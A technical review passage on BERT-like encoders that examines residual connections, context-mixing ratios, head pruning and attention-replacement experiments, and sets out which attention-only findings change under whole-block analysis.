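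At 780 million parameters, the evidence is less clear. He and colleagues replaced the value vectors in the last third of the layers with a learned table with one vector per vocabulary item. The loss fell from 0.722 to 0.714, and the average score on 21 benchmarks rose from 0.260 to 0.272. Computing the value vectors from the embeddings, without a table, lowered the loss to 0.719 but left the benchmark average at 0.259. The tables add many parameters, so some of their benefit may come from extra capacity instead of better access to the original token.

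*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) went further and kept an exact copy of every token's embedding through all layers of a small six-layer model. Attention took its value vectors from this frozen copy, and all updates went into a second stream. The validation loss was 2.66, compared with 2.58 for an ordinary single stream. When attention could update the first stream, the loss was 2.67, so the higher loss seems to come from separating the streams rather than freezing one.

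Perfect preservation is therefore possible in this model with a penalty of about 3%, but it didn't improve the predictions. The models were trained for only one pass over the data, and the small difference between 2.66 and 2.67 could easily be chance. The frozen version also resembles the harmful condition in the 135-million-parameter experiment, because its value vectors contain no context in any layer.

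### A separate stream for early states

Of these experiments, the one on masked diffusion models comes closest to using a pre-norm version of BERT. Like BERT, these models learn to fill in masked tokens using context from both sides, but the proportion of masked tokens varies, and the models can generate text by filling in masks over several rounds. An ordinary model has one residual stream per position. In *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026) gave each position up to four, with learned weights that determine which streams a sublayer takes its input from and which it adds its output to.

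Their main models have 16 layers and about 337 million parameters. The loss on masked tokens was 3.580 with one stream and a learned strength for each update, and 3.547 with two streams. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 2.5% and 5.7% lower than with a standard residual connection. This implies that the loss with the standard connection was about 3.606. Using more than two streams improved the results very little. In a model with a billion parameters, two streams lowered perplexity by 3.5%.

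The two streams took on clearly different roles during training, although the design didn't assign them any. One stream kept changing, while the other stayed close to its state after the first layer. The middle layers hardly used the stable stream. It supplied 6% of the input to the attention and feed-forward sublayers from the second layer to the ninth layer's attention, and received 3% of their output. Later layers began to use it again.

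The content of the preserved state depends on whether the position is masked. At a visible position, the first attention sublayer adds most of its output to the other stream, so the preserved state mainly reflects the token itself. At a masked position, 98% of that output goes into the preserved stream, which therefore keeps an early summary of the context. In both cases the first feed-forward network has already processed the state, so the stream doesn't contain the raw embedding.

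Interventions on the trained model show that this preservation affects the output. The researchers replaced the preserved stream at the ninth layer with the same position's state from the end of the first layer. The loss rose by only 0.006 when they did this at visible positions and by 0.004 at masked ones. Exchanging the states between positions of the same type raised the loss more, and restoring each position's own early state removed at least 95% of that increase. The stream therefore holds information about its particular position that is still useful after eight layers.

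Context accumulates in the other, changing stream. The researchers masked a visible token that helped to predict a masked one, then restored this stream at the masked position from the original run. Restoring it at the second layer's attention sublayer recovered 5.9% of the lost prediction quality, while restoring it at the ninth layer's attention sublayer recovered 88.9%.

Late layers use the separation between the two streams at visible positions. Overwriting both streams at these positions after the thirteenth layer raised the loss by 0.010 when the preserved stream was used and by 0.148 when the changing stream was used. At masked positions, the model benefited from having both streams.

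These results support the idea that a masked-word model benefits from keeping early information intact while it gathers context. They don't show how much a standard pre-norm encoder preserves, because the second stream gives the model room to store information that a single residual vector lacks. The pattern was also weaker in matched left-to-right models, which continued to draw on both streams throughout the middle layers, so the strong separation seems to depend partly on training to fill in masks.

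## Which conclusions from attention-only studies of BERT change?

Whole-block analysis overturns the conclusion, drawn from BERT's attention weights, that each layer builds a token's new vector almost entirely from other tokens. Findings about which other word a head attends to mostly still hold, as do the results of experiments that removed or replaced attention patterns. Attention's small share of each layer explains only part of those experimental results. The relationship between word frequency and context mixing reverses in BERT-base, but not in every BERT model.

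### How much a layer mixes

Tokens in BERT-base place 97% of their attention on other tokens, but the mixing ratio of the whole attention block is 19%. Treating the first figure as the amount of mixing overestimates it about fivefold.

Clark and colleagues observed that most heads put little weight on the current token. This is still true, but the residual connection carries the token's own vector forward whether or not a head attends to it, so the low weight isn't evidence that the vector gets lost.

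"What Does BERT Look At?" suggests that heavy attention to separators works as a "no-op", and the residual connection strengthens this explanation. It adds the token's old vector to the separators' small contribution, so the old vector dominates the sum and passes through nearly unchanged, apart from LN1's rescaling. Without the residual connection, the token would lose its old vector, and LN1 would scale the separators' contribution up to normal length.

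### Syntactic and positional heads

If a head links direct objects to their verbs, the verb or the object receives more attention weight than any other word. The residual path adds only to a token's own term, so it can't change the ranking of the other tokens within a layer. Differences in the length of value vectors can change that ranking, but only if they outweigh the difference in attention.

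In some heads, value vectors would have to differ greatly in length to change which word contributes most. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) describes "positional" heads in the encoders of translation models. These heads give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, and that weight averages more than 0.8. If one word has a weight of 0.8, the others share 0.2, so another word could contribute more only if its value vector were over four times as long. In BERT-base, the lengths of ordinary words' value vectors typically differ from the average by about 22%.

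Syntactic heads are less clear-cut. In the English-to-Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always picking the word at the most common distance from the verb. For a verb's subject, the figures were 45% and 35%. A whole-block analysis might therefore change the top-ranked word more often for these heads. It also adds up all the heads in a layer, which may attend to different words.

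The inference from a head's attention pattern to its importance is weaker. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva et al., 2019) found that a limited set of attention patterns recurs across BERT's heads, and took this as a sign that the model has more parameters than it needs. But two heads with identical attention weights can add quite different vectors if their value and output matrices differ. The paper also found that heads with the same patterns differ in how much they affect performance, and that disabling some heads improved fine-tuned models, neither of which could be learned from attention maps alone.

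### What happens when heads are removed?

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of selected heads to zero, without retraining, in BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI and in a large English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer. Removing a single head from the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and in half of those cases the translations improved. When they reduced one BERT layer at a time to its single best head, accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point, and none of the changes were statistically significant.

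Removing heads from many layers at once does more damage. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how much the loss changes when each head's output is scaled slightly, then removed them in order, least important first. BERT could lose about 40% of its heads on MNLI, and up to 60% on SST-2, without a noticeable effect. The translation model could lose about 20%. Performance on MNLI and translation dropped sharply when more heads were removed.

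Voita and colleagues let the model adapt to losing heads by attaching a gate to each of the encoder's 48 heads, adding a penalty for every open gate, and continuing training. With ten heads left, the English-to-Russian model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, a simpler task, keeping only four heads lowered the score by 0.25 BLEU. With four heads across six layers, at least two layers had no self-attention left. In those layers, only the residual connection carried the tokens' vectors to the feed-forward network.

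Pruning removed heads with positional or syntactic roles last, which is much better evidence of their importance than their attention patterns are. However, some roles moved to other heads during pruning. The experiment therefore shows how few heads the encoder needs after further training, which may be fewer than it relied on before.

### What happens when the patterns are replaced?

Removing a head removes both its attention pattern and its output. Replacing its learned attention weights with uniform or constant ones still leaves an attention output, so it tests whether the learned pattern matters, not whether the model needs context.

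In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) made attention uniform in one layer of BERT-base at a time. They measured how well that layer's vectors predicted brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. With uniform attention, layers 1 to 6 predicted brain activity better for contexts of up to 25 words, while deeper layers other than the last did worse.

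They then tested the altered models on 13 kinds of grammatical agreement. On eight of them, a model with one altered early layer did significantly better than the original. The best result came from changing layer 6 on four of the eight, layer 1 on two, and layer 2 on two. The average of the 13 published accuracies is 88.5% for the original BERT, and 88.3%, 88.2% and 88.8% with uniform attention in layers 1, 2 and 6. Uniform attention in a single early layer therefore seems mostly harmless rather than beneficial. In layer 11, it lowers the average to 86.2%.

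Toneva and Wehbe also replaced the layer's value matrices with the identity matrix. This changes what each token passes on, and perhaps how much the layer mixes, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the attention pattern.

In a cleaner test, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced each head's attention matrix with its average over many texts and left the value matrices alone. They tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a later encoder), training a small classifier on the frozen models' vectors for each of six tasks. Replacing every matrix lowered the score by an average of 8% of its original value, and never by more than 20%. Replacing half of them usually caused almost no loss. Models that originally performed better lost more.

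The researchers also tried two replacements for RoBERTa-base that remove context altogether. In one, each token attends only to itself. In the other, attention outputs nothing. The table gives the scores on five of the six tasks, where higher is better:

| Attention in every head | Grammaticality (CoLA) | Inference (MNLI) | Sentiment (SST-2) | Finding names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
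| Learned weights | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Averaged weights | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| No attention output | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The last two rows are nearly the same, so an attention output helps only if it contains information from other tokens. Averaged weights recover most of what the model loses on finding names, but only about a quarter of what it loses on inference. The importance of sentence-specific patterns therefore depends heavily on the task.

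Finding names is the clearest test of the five because the classifier has to label each token from that token's own vectors. For tasks about whole sentences, the classifier combines the vectors of all tokens, so it has information from every word even if the model mixes nothing. That probably explains why sentiment accuracy is still 0.80 without attention.

Averaged weights work as well as they do partly because many heads have similar attention patterns from one sentence to the next. In about 90% of RoBERTa-base's averaged matrices, tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% of the matrices put most of their weight on the classification token or separators. Hassid and colleagues moved the separators to fixed positions, which makes it easier for a constant matrix to reproduce this second pattern.

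Replacing all the patterns harmed masked-word prediction more. The negative log perplexity, where higher is better, fell by 1 to 1.5 in the base models except ELECTRA-base, where it fell by only 0.44. The researchers attribute the larger drops to the models' specialization in the task they were trained on, since ELECTRA-base was trained on a different task. But ELECTRA-base also started at −3.51, compared with about −2 for the others, so its score had less room to fall. Filling in a mask may simply depend more on sentence-specific attention. In the sentence about Martha, the prediction depends on attention from the mask token to "pictures", wherever that word appears.

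### Does attention's small share explain these results?

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that discarding the learned attention patterns may not matter much if the residual path and LN1 already reduce most of attention's signal.

The strong residual path plausibly explains why removing a single head does so little, because it limits the damage in any one layer. In BERT-base, the context vector before LN1 is about 0.29 times as long as the token's own term. If all twelve heads contribute equally to the context vector, and their contributions are at right angles to one another and to the token's own term, each contribution has a length of $0.29/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.08$. Removing one head then changes the block's vector by about 8% of its length, but changes the context vector alone by 29%. Removing eleven heads changes the block's vector by 27% and the context vector alone by 96%.

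But a small share can't explain why averaged weights do so much less harm than no attention at all. Let $c$ be the original context vector and $c'$ a replacement of the same length, at an angle $\theta$ to it. Removing the context changes the block's vector by $\|c\|$, while replacing it changes the vector by

$$\|c - c'\| = \|c\|\sqrt{2(1 - \cos\theta)}$$

This is larger than $\|c\|$ whenever $\cos\theta$ is below 0.5. A replacement at right angles to the original would change the vector 41% more than removing the context would. In RoBERTa-base, however, averaged attention weights did better than no attention output on all six tasks, although both kept the residual path. The replacement vectors must therefore either resemble the original ones or preserve what the task requires, but we can't tell which from their length relative to the residual vector.

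Translation quality also depends heavily on some attention layers. Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in the translation model's last encoder-decoder attention layer, which brings source-language information into the decoder, and quality fell by 13.56 BLEU. Much of the head-removal evidence comes from translation models, while the low mixing ratios come from masked language models, so attention may contribute relatively more in translation models.

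Models may also tolerate head pruning because some heads are redundant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified attention model with $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features, and finds that about $H - F$ heads can be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one head per feature. The pruning procedure rescales the remaining output to compensate for the missing heads, so a weak attention output doesn't explain the tolerance. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that spreading a fixed number of key dimensions over several heads reduces interference between the relations they represent, until each head has too few dimensions. The paper says this predicts both specialized heads and a range in which pruning is safe.

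Redundancy and a strong residual path could both contribute. Either way, the experiments don't show that attention is unimportant in BERT-like encoders. These models often don't need the learned weights of many heads, but their performance drops a lot on several tasks if no information passes between tokens.

### Word frequency and context mixing

In the frequency ranks that Kobayashi and colleagues compared with mixing ratios, a higher number means a rarer word. A negative correlation therefore means that common words have *higher* mixing ratios than rare ones. The table gives the rank correlations for all six sizes of BERT:

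| Model | Attention weights | Attention norms | Norms with the residual path | With the residual path and LN1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.44 | −0.53 | −0.83 | −0.71 |
| BERT-base | 0.16 | −0.39 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| BERT-medium | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| BERT-small | −0.05 | 0.26 | −0.22 | 0.19 |
| BERT-mini | −0.52 | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BERT-tiny | −0.75 | −0.62 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

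In BERT-base, attention weights suggest that rare words take in slightly more context than common ones. Attention norms show the opposite, with common words like "the" getting a larger share of their new vectors from context than rare words do. This relationship becomes much stronger when the residual connection is also included.

The paper describes this as BERT discounting the information of frequent words. That description matches the sign of the correlation if it refers to how much a word contributes to its *own* new vector. The mixing ratio doesn't measure how much "the" contributes to other tokens, which the same group studied in 2020 when they found that frequent words have shorter value vectors. They present the newer result as a stronger form of that trend, but the mixing ratio measures what a token receives rather than what it passes on.

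For models of BERT-base's size, the direction of the correlation is reliable. It is the same on all four datasets, and excluding the classification token and separators makes little difference. With the residual path included, the correlation averages −0.79 across the 25 retrained copies, with a standard deviation of 0.02. With LN1 also included, it averages −0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the original model's −0.54 is stronger than is typical.

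In the small models BERT-mini and BERT-tiny, the result is the opposite. Common words appear to mix more when measured by attention weights, but rare words appear to mix more when the measure includes the residual path. Kobayashi's group propose that a model needs enough capacity to learn to discount frequent words, as some older methods for summarizing texts and building sentence vectors do deliberately. That could be right, but a comparison of six models that differ in both depth and width can't establish it.

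### Report share, ranking and effect separately

Attention-only studies often used the same attention weights to answer three questions: how much a layer mixes context into each token's representation, which tokens that context comes from, and how much it affects the output. Anyone analyzing an encoder should measure each separately.

Studies should first report each layer's mixing ratio and exactly where it was measured, such as before LN1 or after LN2, because in BERT-small even the sign of the frequency correlation depends on the measurement point. They should average mask tokens and ordinary words separately, since mask tokens take in more context in the middle and late layers.

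A ranking of a token's context should leave out the token's own entry. Otherwise a strong residual path can make an important word look irrelevant, as may have happened to the cue words in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. When the ranking covers several layers rather than just one, the strength of the residual path can also change the order of the other tokens.

Measuring a head's effect on the output requires an intervention. The analyst should report whether the intervention removed the head's output or only replaced its attention weights, how many heads it changed at once, and whether the model could adapt to the change. Each of these choices can affect the result. For example, BERT's performance barely drops when a single layer keeps only one of its heads, but BERT performs badly on MNLI when well over 40% of all its heads are removed.

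For the sentence about Martha, this means reporting the mask token's mixing ratio at a given layer, the rank of "pictures" among the other words, and the change in the probability of "do" when "pictures" contributes nothing at that layer.
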